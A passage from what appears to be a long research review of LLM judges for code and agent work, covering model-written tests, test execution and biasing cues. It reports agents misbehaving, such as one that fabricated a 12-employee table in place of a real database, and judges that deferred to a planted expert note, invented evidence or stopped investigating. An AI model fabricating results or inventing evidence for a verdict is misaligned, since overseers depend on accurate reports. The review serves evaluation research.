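Edge cases are easy to get wrong even within the allowed range. The judge correctly rejected the power-strip program, but in its reasoning it said that at least one strip is always necessary. That is false when B = 1, because the house already has a socket. A test writer who made the same mistake would expect an output of 1 instead of 0, causing the judge to reject correct programs.

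### How well models recognise a good test case

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models can tell good test cases from bad ones. It contains 5,352 pairs from recent competition problems. In 840 of them, the judge sees a problem and two test cases, one with a wrong expected output, and has to pick the correct one. In the rest, it chooses between two programs or two repairs of a faulty program.

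To create these test cases, the researchers gave three strong models a problem and an input, asked each for the output, and compared the result with the known answer. The judges graded each pair of candidates in both orders, and the general-purpose models wrote their own answer before comparing them. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Choosing the right test case | Choosing the right program |
|---|---|---|
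| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.3% | 53.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 54.1% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 77.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 79.5% | 82.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge in the test-case experiment, did barely better than guessing. If it can't recognise a wrong expected output, it probably can't correct its own faulty tests in the second call. Qwen3-8B was fairly good at choosing programs but poor at choosing test cases, so a model that judges code well may still write unreliable tests.

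But these pairs are harder than the average test case. The benchmark includes only problems on which the test-writing models got some outputs right and some wrong, and many are harder than beginner-contest problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 65.2% on the 184 test-case pairs that the researchers classed as easy and 49.3% on the 494 they classed as hard.

A simpler remedy is to delete comments with a short script before the judge sees the code. This completely removes four of the six cues in Moon and colleagues' study, which are comments, but does nothing about variable names or unused functions. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang and colleagues removed the comments from candidate programs, and the average accuracy of twelve judges fell only from 70.3% to 69.3%. That is a much smaller loss than the 4.9 points Gemini 2.0 Flash lost with test cases.

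### Hypothesis 2: the tests miss the bug

Three correct test cases may still miss a bug. The power-strip program is wrong only when B is at least 2 and less than A, which covers 171 of the 380 allowed inputs, or 45%. Three inputs picked at random would include at least one of these 83% of the time. If a bug affected only 5% of inputs, three random tests would miss it 86% of the time.

Models don't pick test inputs at random, and a good test writer will target likely mistakes. But tests that miss the bug could make bias worse, because the judge then has both three passed tests and a "correct code" comment as reasons to approve the program. With test cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash still approved 30.3% of the incorrect programs when no cue was present. Poor coverage may account for some of those approvals.

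### Hypothesis 3: the judge imagines the wrong output

The judge also has to predict what the program would print, which models can do well for short functions. *CWM* (2025) describes an open model that predicted outputs on CRUXEval, a standard set of such functions, with 94% accuracy when it reasoned freely and 88% when it traced the program line by line. If it is right 94% of the time on each test and its errors are independent, it would get all three predictions right 83% of the time. If each expected output is also right 90% of the time, both steps would succeed on all three tests only 61% of the time.

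Models have more trouble reasoning about longer programs. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) argues that the simple programs in CRUXEval make models look better at this than they are. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) also found gaps in models' ability to predict exact outputs without running the code.

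A cue can still influence this step, and the judge sees the expected output before predicting what the program will return. A judge already inclined to rate the program correct may therefore give the expected output as its prediction.

*MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure that guards against this. GPT-4o writes the test cases and checks each one several times, and the system discards any that fail a check. The judge then receives only the inputs. It simulates the program line by line, tracking the variables, and gives an output, which the system compares with the hidden answer. The system repeats each simulation and takes the majority result.

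Even so, test cases worked poorly as the only basis for a verdict. Using them alone, GPT-4o was right on 55% of 100 competition-level problems from the APPS benchmark and on 60.3% of the easier programs in HumanEval-X. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 65% and 85%, respectively, when asked directly whether the code was correct.

The simulated tests were more useful as part of a longer search. In the full system, the judge tries different sequences of checks, and a sequence earns a reward if its verdict agrees with the simulated tests. On the APPS problems, a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78% with this reward and 65% when the reward came from a majority vote among its own answers. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy without adding cues, so their results don't show whether hiding the expected outputs reduces bias.

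### How to find out which hypothesis is right

Moon and colleagues have a correct program for every problem, so their data would allow a direct test of the model's test cases. Running the correct program on the model's inputs would show how many of its expected outputs were wrong. Running the incorrect program on the same inputs would show how many bugs the tests could have caught.

A tester could then repeat the experiment with verified test cases, changing nothing else. If accuracy recovers, faulty tests caused the loss. If "correct code" still raises approvals by 7 or 8 points, the bias must enter when the judge reads the program or weighs the results. Hiding the expected outputs until the judge has written its predictions would help distinguish the two. If the predictions are right and the judge approves the program despite a failed test, better test cases won't help, and a fixed rule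 should decide the verdict instead of the judge.

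## Running the tests and letting the judge gather evidence

In the test-case experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge had to predict what each program would print. Running the program removes the need to guess. It should also avoid many biases, because a comment in the code can't change the output. How much bias it prevents depends on what turns the output into a verdict, and there are three common designs.

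| Design | How the verdict is reached | Where a cue can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | A fixed rule, such as "reject if any test fails" | On the test writer, if it sees the program |
| Judge with test results | A model reads the program and the results, then decides | On how the judge weighs the results |
| Tool-using judge | A model chooses what to run or inspect, then decides | On what the judge checks, how it reads the findings, and the verdict |

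Suppose the `largest` function again carries its boastful comment. Given [−3, −1], it returns 0 instead of −1, so a fixed rule rejects it with or without the comment. An LLM judge that sees the same result could still dismiss it as a minor slip in expert code. A judge that uses tools to test the code itself might never try negative numbers.

The comment can affect the fixed rule only through the tests, and only if the model that writes them was given the program. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, calls getting the expected outputs right a central challenge, because the outputs a model writes can match what a faulty program does.

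### When the tests alone decide

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write tests for each of 164 short Python tasks from the task description alone. They then ran those tests on 2,464 solutions. A much more thorough set of tests had already shown that 1,560 of the solutions were correct and 904 were wrong.

| Model that wrote the tests | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
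|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 98% |

Comments in a solution could not have swayed these verdicts, but most of the verdicts on correct solutions were wrong. Even the tests written by the 72-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict on only about 62% of the solutions, slightly less than the 63% that approving everything would have achieved. The same model did much better when it read each solution and judged it directly, with an F1 score of 0.90 compared with 0.59 for its tests. F1 combines the share of approved solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are approved.

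Newer models have the same problem. With reasoning switched off, tests written by GPT-5.1 accepted 36% of correct solutions, and those written by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 44%. On a subset of 80 tasks, switching reasoning on raised the acceptance rate from 49% to 79% for Opus, but the rate for GPT-5.1 fell from 39% to 32%.

The main fault in the tests was wrong expected outputs. In a separate run with Qwen2.5-14B, 70% of the test sets ran properly but rejected the reference solution because they expected the wrong result, while only 9% crashed. Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong expected output with the reference solution's output. The share of test sets that accepted the reference solution rose from 21% to 69%, and these sets still rejected 95% of wrong solutions. The model had chosen inputs that exposed wrong solutions but had miscalculated the correct outputs. Wrong expected outputs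 are therefore a more likely explanation than poor coverage for Gemini 2.0 Flash's loss of accuracy, although the models and tasks were different.

A less demanding safeguard is to discard any test set that rejects a program known to be correct. For the four Qwen2.5 models, this cut the rate of wrong rejections from 58–81% to 1–5%, but only 20–39% of the test sets survived. The low error rates also depend partly on style, since Qwen models had written all the solutions. In the separate run with Qwen2.5-14B, the surviving tests wrongly rejected 1.0% of the Qwen solutions but 6.4% of solutions by other model families. Both safeguards require a correct program, and someone who has one may not need a judge. A few input-output examples checked by hand are a weaker substitute for the correct program.

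Tests for real software projects are harder to write. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents' patches, which are proposed changes to existing code. They kept a model-written test only if it failed on the code before the patch, which suggests that it detects the missing behaviour. If the patched code still failed the test, rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time. If the patched code passed, accepting the patch was right only 30% of the time. About 30% of the patches that changed any code were acceptable, so a pass added almost no information. Both rates come from about 20 patches at most, but the difference makes sense because a single test can expose a defect but can't show that a patch has none.

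### Tests, people and an LLM judge on the same code

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared all three ways of grading in *LMR-BENCH*. They removed functions from the code behind 23 research papers and asked models to rewrite them, using the paper and the rest of the code. Six systems attempted each of the 28 tasks, producing 168 functions. Researchers prepared about three tests per function and took the expected outputs from runs of the original code, which avoids the miscalculated answers that spoiled the model-written tests. The LLM judge compared each new function with the original, and people graded the functions too.

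Of the 168 functions, 61 passed their tests. People marked 52 as completely correct, and the judge marked only 31. The gap was widest for GPT-4.1 without an agent's tools, where 12 functions passed, people marked 9 as completely correct, and the judge marked 2.

People and the judge agreed on 62.5% of the functions and directly contradicted each other on 9.5%. In nearly all the contradictions, people accepted a function that the judge rejected. Yan and colleagues think the judge relied too much on similarity to the original code. If so, similarity was a cue, since a function can work equally well when written differently, and test results don't depend on how it is written.

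The judge was the strictest of the three, but the comparison doesn't show which was the most accurate. Three tests can miss a fault, and the human graders sometimes gave credit to unfamiliar but plausible code that produced the wrong output. In *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), developers who assessed patches independently also agreed poorly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose substantially when they all worked from the same list of requirements. The study also found that passing tests often isn't enough to make a patch fit for real use.

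### When the judge sees the results

Guo and colleagues also measured how well judges use test results that are certain to be right. Six judges reviewed 122 patches, 90 defective and 32 acceptable. They first worked from organised but unchecked notes about what each patch might have missed, then from the results of the projects' official tests.

| Judge | Defective patches caught | Acceptable patches rejected |
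|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 69% → 96% | 66% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% → 100% | 41% → 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

The improvement is large, but the official tests also define which patches count as defective, so a script that copied the test result would have been right on all 122 patches. Two of the judges matched that accuracy and four did worse, so none of them improved on the test results alone.

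Some of the mistakes were simple misreadings. On another set of 61 correct patches, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 49, even with the official test results. In every wrong rejection the researchers examined, the judge had written that the official tests failed when the results showed they had passed.

Unchecked warnings may have caused other mistakes. The researchers had chosen the better of two formats for each judge on a separate set of patches. For two judges, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, that format kept the unchecked warnings next to the test results, and only those two rejected acceptable patches. They are also different models from the other four, so this is only a hint that a judge may give weight to an unchecked warning even when a test passes.

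Weaker evidence has a much smaller effect. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six current models reviewed short programs with and without the results of running the examples given in the task description. Seeing the results lowered the rate of wrong rejections by only 1.5 percentage points, to 14.4%. Of the verdicts on correct programs, 96 changed to approval and 57 to rejection. In two stronger models tested separately, Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.7 Plus, the results did not reduce wrong rejections. The small effect may be reasonable, since a program can pass the given examples and still fail on other inputs. But the paper also cites an experiment in which telling two judges that all the tests had passed made no significant difference to their verdicts.

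### When the judge investigates for itself

A judge with tools can run the program, try its own inputs and examine files or databases, so it doesn't depend on somebody else's tests. The same code-review study let OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, run Python while it reviewed 300 short programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the 143 correct ones. On average, the six models without tools rejected 8.8% of correct programs from the same benchmark, although GPT-6 Luna, a related OpenAI model, rejected 16.8%.

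The session logs show that the tools contributed little to the verdicts. The agent ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but it ran the program it was supposed to judge in only one. In 168, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, which checked whether the fix worked but not whether the original was broken.

The largest study of bias in tool-using judges is *Grounded but Not Immune*, from November 2026. Its judges graded the work of AI agents on five sets of tasks: changing a database, organising files, checking claims on the web, working in a command-line environment (Terminal-Bench 2.0), and fixing bugs in open-source software (SWE-Bench Verified). Each judge received the full record of the agent's work and tools to inspect the result, and had to investigate before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. Automatic checks determined the correct verdict.

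Each judge graded every item three times without a cue, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a one-sentence cue telling the judge, without evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The judge graded the item three more times, and the researchers again took the majority verdict. A harmful flip is a correct verdict that became wrong after the cue was added.

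| Tasks | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Files | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% | 33% |
| Web claims | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% | 21% |
| Command line | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% | 25% |
| Bug fixes | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% | 22% |
| All five | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% | 25% |

The totals in the last row and column are calculated from the published counts. The paper's summary says that the note overturned "up to 40%" of correct verdicts, which fits the overall figure for Opus, but the rate was much higher for some combinations of model and task. The 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks is 36 of 47 verdicts. Some of these flips are noise, because a majority of three runs can change by chance and the researchers didn't grade the uncued items a second time.

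The researchers suggest that judges reverse their verdicts less often when they can settle the question by running a test, as they can with bug fixes. The figures support this only weakly. On average, judges reversed their verdicts no less often on bug fixes than on web claims, and Opus and GPT-OSS-120B each reversed more than a third of their correct verdicts on bug fixes. Sonnet reversed only 3%, but this may have another cause, since Sonnet 4.6 had also done the work it was grading on those tasks.

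A judge's accuracy without the note was a poor predictor of how well it resisted the note. Opus was the most accurate of the four without it, at 76.3%, but its accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four, if the note appeared only where the judge was right. Sonnet's fell from 74.7% to 66.8%.

### The wording and source of the note

A timid note also swayed the judges, but less than a firm one. The judges reversed 8% of their correct verdicts when the note came from someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought it might be incomplete, compared with 26% for the expert's note in the same analysis.

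To find out which features of a note matter, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a different task. It marked which of seven or nine types of error appeared in each of 138 failed pieces of work. The note named all the types, and the researchers measured the percentage of previously unmarked types that Sonnet now marked.

| What the note did | Additional error types marked |
|---|---|
| Stated that the errors were present | 46% to 65% |
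| Asked the judge to check for them | 22% to 24% |
| Named a domain expert as the source | 80% |
| Named no source | 62% |
| Named an automated checker | 54% |
| Named an earlier LLM judge | 38% |
| Described the errors as "definitely" present | 62% |
| Described them as "possibly" present | 22% |

The rows come from three comparisons that used slightly different sentences, so percentages are comparable only within the first two rows, within the next four, and within the last two. Some of the extra marks may have been correct, because the work really had failed and there was no answer key for the error types. Even so, it is hard to see why the same errors would be more common when an expert mentions them than when a checker does.

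The note's placement also made a difference. The strongest note produced 77% of the possible additional marks when it was in the system prompt, which holds the judge's standing instructions. It produced 66% when it was in a message after the record of the agent's work, and 43% when it was inside that record.

Notes that the work had failed were generally more persuasive than notes that it had succeeded. On database tasks, failure notes reversed 61% of correct approvals, while success notes reversed 34% of correct rejections. For web claims, the figures were 53% and 14%. Bug fixes were the exception, with 21% and 36%. Outside bug fixing, a careless note from an earlier reviewer is therefore more likely to get good work rejected than to get bad work approved.

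### More checking did not always help

The two open-weight judges made fewer harmful flips when they investigated more, as we would expect if investigation protects a judge, but the two proprietary Claude judges made more. The correlation between the number of rounds of investigation and harmful flips was −0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B, −0.12 for Qwen3-235B, +0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet.

These correlations are weak and don't show that investigating more made the Claude judges worse. A difficult item can cause both a long investigation and a flip. The note itself can also prolong the investigation. In one published example, the judge already had good evidence of success but ran more checks to reconcile it with the expert's opinion. The results do show that a long investigation is not evidence that the judge resisted a cue.

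### Three ways of going wrong

The researchers compared cued and uncued runs on the same items and sorted the harmful flips into three types.

In over-trust, the judge finds the right evidence and reaches the right conclusion, but then gives the verdict stated in the note instead. One agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The uncued judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and approved the work. The cued judge also confirmed this and acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

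In hallucination, the judge invents support for the note. In one case, an agent had sorted nine files into folders by size, and the cued judge found all nine in the right place. It then failed the work, claiming that the official check would look in a different folder.

Under-investigation means the judge stops gathering evidence too early. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 instead. The uncued judge used its tools 30 times, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. The cued judge, which had read that the work was complete, used its tools 11 times, never queried the real tables and rated the work 95% complete.

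Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. The open-weight judges' harmful flips were split more evenly among over-trust, under-investigation and hallucination (invented evidence). Three other models classified the flips by majority vote, and three people independently checked 97 of them. The people classed 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% (9 flips) as hallucination. The models had labelled 26 of the same 97 flips as hallucination, so the published share of hallucination is probably too high.

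All of these labels are based on what the judge wrote, which may not reveal what caused its verdict. Still, the common pattern matters for choosing a remedy, because better tools can help a judge that stopped too early but do little for one that has confirmed all 200 records and then defers to a note.

### Four remedies and what they cost

The researchers tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6, with the expert's note in the system prompt.

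The guard instruction is one extra line warning that any earlier review may be unreliable and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The evidence checklist makes the judge list the task's requirements and cite something it observed for each one. The learned guidance is a longer set of instructions about verifying claims and testing each requirement, drawn from the judge's past failures. The second pass reviews only verdicts of failure, without tools, and overturns any that don't cite a specific observed fault.

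A remedy can also prevent helpful flips, in which the note corrects a wrong verdict. The last column below is calculated, not published, and assumes that 75% of the judge's uncued verdicts are right, which is close to Sonnet's actual figure, and that the note always contradicts the judge.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts corrected | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69% |
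| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | 74% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 68% |
| Learned guidance | 8% | 13% | 72% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | 70% |

The guard instruction worked best. It prevented 13 of every 18 harmful flips, but also 18 of every 30 helpful ones. This brings accuracy almost back to 75%, because a judge that is right three times out of four has far more correct verdicts to protect than wrong ones to fix. The paper emphasises that the stronger remedies removed more helpful flips than harmful ones, which is true in percentage points but doesn't account for this imbalance. By the same accuracy calculation, the checklist did worse than no remedy. It prevented few harmful flips, perhaps because an over-trusting judge has already found the evidence, and it lost more than a third of the helpful ones.

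Many of the lost corrections were luck anyway. In the researchers' analysis of all four judges, 29% of helpful flips came from simply accepting a note that happened to be right, 38% from reinterpreting evidence the judge already had, and 33% from a new, decisive check. In one of those checks, the web page that would settle a claim about a director's favourite films was blocked. The uncued judge assumed the claim was true, while the cued judge found an archived copy of the page showing that the claim was false.

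The results for the guard instruction and the learned guidance probably overstate how well they work, because the researchers knew what kind of cue to expect when they wrote both. They tested the remedies on only one judge, and the 18% starting rate is higher than Sonnet's 11% in the main experiment.

Deleting the earlier verdict is more reliable, as it is with other cues the judge doesn't need. If the earlier reviewer noticed something specific, the designer can keep that observation and drop the conclusion, for example by asking the judge to check whether the real employee tables were used. Requests to check affected Sonnet's judgments much less than assertions did, and they keep the part of the note that can help the judge investigate better.

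### Who should have the last word

When a trustworthy test exists, its result should decide the question it tests by a fixed rule. If the result is passed to a judge instead, the judge could misread it or be swayed by a biasing cue.

Each test should accept a program known to be correct and reject one known to be wrong before its results are trusted. Checking only correct programs can miss a test that never fails. The code-review replication found such a case in the files Jin and Chen released with their 2026 study. For one benchmark, the test code defined its checks but never ran them, so all 533 correct programs passed, along with 252 buggy ones.

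A failed test is a good reason to reject a program, but a program that passes may still have errors the test doesn't cover. A judge is most useful for finding those errors, provided it has to support an objection with an input that the program handles wrongly. Someone can then run the program on that input and compare the result with the task description.

Jin and Chen's filter overturns a rejection when the judge's proposed fix changes nothing or makes things worse. In the replication, the filter cut wrong rejections of Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, while wrong approvals rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The results were almost the same using only the examples in the task description as using the benchmark's hidden tests, so the filter doesn't depend on already having good tests.

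The rejections that the filter kept were often justified. In 82 cases, the program and the judge's fix gave different outputs on some generated input. The researcher examined these cases and found that the task description supported the fix in 57 and the supposedly correct program in 2. Most of the others involved inputs that the task didn't clearly allow. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also found a few programs that had passed their tests but that the judge was right to reject. Always accepting the existing tests' verdict would have missed these faults, while always accepting the judge's would have kept its false alarms.

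Running the code can't resolve disagreements about what the output should be. The expected output has to come from a person or a trusted reference program, and it can then become a new test. Readability and fitness for real use also need a judge or a person to grade them, but those grades should stay separate from the verdict on correctness so that good presentation can't make up for a failed test.

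## Warning the judge about the bias or asking it to review its verdict

A designer can warn the judge about a bias even when other remedies don't apply. Running code can't show whether an essay is good, and some cues, such as length or tone, can't be deleted because they are part of the answer. A warning takes only a sentence or two, and for tool-using judges, a one-line warning worked better than the more elaborate remedies.

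Researchers have tried two other methods besides the counter-prompt, which comes before the verdict, and self-review, which comes after it. One is a general instruction to be objective that doesn't mention any particular bias. The other is to show the judge worked examples, which are graded items where following the cue would have been wrong.

The papers use these names loosely. Wang and colleagues use "self-reflection" to mean a general instruction in the original prompt, so the judge has no earlier verdict to review. Yin and colleagues' standard prompt already tells the judge to avoid bias and be objective. Their results therefore show the effect of naming a bias in addition to giving that general instruction, not the effect of adding a warning to a prompt that never mentions fairness.

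### A warning against persuasion

Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o write deliberately incorrect solutions for up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks. They then added seven kinds of persuasive sentence, including flattery, appeals to pity and appeals to the judge's own past decisions. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5. Because every solution was wrong, any increase caused by a persuasive sentence made the grade less fair. All 14 judges gave higher scores in some conditions. Appeals to past decisions had the strongest effect, and the largest increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 8%.

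The researchers tested remedies on one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, and one benchmark, MATH. In one test, they told the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. This weakened the effects of some appeals, such as those to pity and past decisions, but not of others, such as those to the judge's identity or to returning a favour. Asking the judge to reason tended to enlarge the effects.

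Hwang and colleagues conclude that targeted prompting can't effectively reduce the influence of persuasion. Their test is too small to show this, because persuasion barely changed the scores even with the ordinary prompt. The most effective kind of persuasive sentence raised Qwen's average score on MATH from 3.57 to 3.63. Appeals to pity raised it by 0.01, or one point in total across 100 solutions.

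The judge also gave wrong solutions an average of 3.57 out of 5 before anyone tried to influence it, which is a bigger problem than persuasion. Some of those solutions may have deserved partial credit, but a warning about persuasion won't help the judge catch an arithmetic mistake it has overlooked.

A warning can also increase a judge's bias. GPT-4o gave wrong solutions lower scores on all six benchmarks when they claimed majority support. If it ignored the claim, those scores would rise. A warning that made it penalize the claim more heavily would lower them further. This would look like an improvement because the solutions are wrong, but it would move the scores further from what GPT-4o would give without the claim.

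### A targeted prompt, a self-check and worked examples

Wang and colleagues tested remedies on the same five judges they had used to compare reasoning and ordinary models. Their targeted prompt warned about majority opinion, authority, answer order and irrelevant details together. The self-check used the general instruction described above. For the worked examples, they gave the judge five items for each bias, with an explanation of why the cue should not decide the answer.

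The table gives the average accuracy of the five judges on the Truthy preference pairs and the ten-option chemistry questions. The cue always supported a wrong answer. The last three columns show accuracy with both the cue and the remedy.

| Cue and data | No cue | Cue, no remedy | Targeted prompt | Self-check | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, preferences | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
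| False majority, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Expert endorsement, preferences | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Expert endorsement, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

Against a false majority, the targeted prompt raised accuracy by 19 points on preferences and lowered it by 2 on chemistry. On chemistry there was no loss of accuracy to reverse, because the false majority had changed 41% of the judges' answers without changing their average accuracy. A better test would have been whether fewer answers changed with the prompt, but the paper reports only accuracy. In the two rows where the cue reduced accuracy substantially, the targeted prompt brought it back to within about two points of its level without the cue.

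Worked examples did more than that, raising accuracy on preferences to 74% and 78%. Removing a bias should not raise accuracy well above its level without the cue, which averaged between 63% and 71% on the same data in all four of the paper's experiments. The examples may have made the judges better in general or taught them that the answer with the cue is wrong. In the published examples about majorities, authority and order, the cue always supports a wrong answer, as the majority claims and endorsements do in the test. Rejecting that answer leaves only the right one when there are two options but leaves nine when there are ten, which may be why the gains on chemistry were smaller.

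Llama 3.3's chemistry score with worked examples is hard to believe. It scored 81% under the false-majority cue, compared with 35% with no cue and no remedy, and five examples can't teach a model that much chemistry. R1 has the same figure in the same column, so Llama's may be a copying error. With Llama excluded, worked examples lower the average from 52% to 47%.

The results don't support the paper's claim that the self-check is particularly effective for reasoning models. In three of the four rows of the table, the two reasoning models and the three ordinary ones gained almost the same amount on average. The reasoning models gained more only against a false majority on preferences, where they gained 12 points and the ordinary models gained 8.

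The verdicts in the examples matter too. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) showed Llama 3.1 8B four worked examples, then had it judge answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. When three of the four examples ended in "accept", the judge accepted 86% of 200 answers on one dataset, where people accepted 56.5%, and 83% on a second dataset, where people accepted 63.5%. When only one or two examples ended in "accept", the judge stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. Only one set of examples had three acceptances, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

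A safer set of worked examples would have equal numbers of each verdict. It would also include items where the answer with the cue is right, so the judge can't learn to reject the cue itself.

### Seven biases in newer judges

Yin and colleagues compared a counter-prompt, which warns the judge about the bias by name, with self-review on three newer models, using 500 items for each of seven biases. Each cell lists the results for the standard prompt, the counter-prompt and self-review, in that order. The figures are accuracy, except for answer order, where they show how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

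| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False citations | 78.8, 90.6, 84.4 | 71.2, 82.8, 82.4 | 51.0, 74.8, 65.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0, 99.0, 99.4 | 92.4, 96.0, 96.2 | 92.8, 96.4, 96.2 |
| Positive tone | 86.4, 90.8, 89.8 | 86.2, 86.0, 89.4 | 78.9, 81.2, 82.5 |
| False majority | 95.4, 96.8, 97.4 | 88.4, 89.0, 92.8 | 90.2, 95.8, 96.2 |
| Length | 94.0, 95.2, 98.6 | 95.0, 94.4, 95.8 | 76.4, 75.4, 91.6 |
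| Formatting | 97.6, 96.8, 98.4 | 95.2, 94.6, 97.2 | 91.2, 90.8, 95.6 |
| Answer order | 87.4, 85.6, 91.8 | 80.0, 83.9, 78.2 | 83.7, 86.4, 87.8 |

Self-review improved 20 of the 21 results. The warning improved 13, lowered 7 and left 1 unchanged, so the paper's description of its gains as "consistent" overstates them. Most of the warning's benefit came from false citations, where it raised accuracy by 16 points on average, compared with 1.3 points across the other six cues. Self-review raised accuracy by an average of 10 points against false citations and 3.6 points across the other six.

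With the warning, Claude's consistency when the answers swapped places fell from 87.4% to 85.6%, but that is only nine pairs out of 500 and could easily be chance. The other two judges became more consistent. Still, the judge is told to reconsider if it finds itself leaning towards the first answer, which could do harm if it already favours the second.

Part of the benefit of self-review may come from reasoning in writing. Under the standard prompt, the judge cannot explain its verdict, but during the review it must analyze the answers step by step before deciding again. This could explain Gemma's 15-point gain on the length test, which uses mathematics problems. For Claude, naming the bias also seems to have mattered. A review for "any systematic bias" raised its accuracy on the length test only from 94.0% to 94.8%, while a review that named length raised it to 98.6%. Averaged over the seven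 cues, the gain was 1.8 points with the general review and 3.1 with the specific one.

Yin and colleagues also tried a separate critic, a model from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) trained to detect bias in other judges' verdicts. Its training covered four of the seven biases. On the other three, it made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases. It also made all three judges less consistent when the answer order changed, even though its training covered that bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. Having a judge review its own verdict usually worked better than using the separate critic.

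### Why self-review fixed only 28 of 106 errors

With the standard prompt, Claude chose the wrong answer in 106 of the 500 pairs with false citations. Self-review corrected 28 of these errors and introduced no new ones. The warning corrected 62 and, judging from the totals, introduced about three new errors.

Self-review did worse because the critic has to decide whether the verdict "exhibits bias" rather than whether it is right. Bias depends on why the judge chose an answer, but the critic isn't shown any reasons because the judge wasn't allowed to give them. The prompt also tells the critic to report bias only when there is clear, specific evidence and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased, and a choice without reasons is nearly always ambiguous.

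In one published case, the question was what link Wakefield's Lancet paper on autism confirmed. One answer said, hesitantly, that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The other said that Wakefield documented a link in a 1998 Lancet paper. As judge, Claude chose the second. As critic, it then noted that the journal had retracted the paper and that Wakefield had committed fraud. But it decided that the judge had probably chosen the answer because it addressed the question more directly, so it reported no bias, and the judge kept its wrong verdict.

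Claude's preference for its own verdicts doesn't seem to be the cause. When Yin and colleagues told Claude that a different model had made the choice, its accuracy after review changed by at most 0.8 points on any of the seven biases. Asking the critic whether the chosen answer is true and showing it the judge's reasoning would be more promising, but they tested neither.

The warning avoids the question of motive because it comes before the verdict. The judge is told that fake references don't make a claim more correct and that a casual or unsure answer may still be right. In the Wakefield case, this warning was enough for Claude to choose the right answer.

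### Ignoring citations or penalising them?

Yin and colleagues put citations only on wrong answers, so a warned judge could score higher either by ignoring the citations and deciding on the facts or by penalising answers that have them. They also rewrote the right answers to sound casual or hesitant, so the pairs differed in more than citations.

Claude would reach the published 90.6% if the warning made it reject the cited answer in 56% of pairs, whatever the content. It could then score no more than 44% when the citations were on the right answers. This is an extreme case, and the warning doesn't tell the judge either to reject citations or to avoid penalising them. But the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised invented citations even without a warning.

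*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) provides a better test by adding citations to right, wrong and equally good answers. The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. The prompts ranged from an ordinary request for the better answer to a strict instruction to call a tie whenever both final answers were correct.

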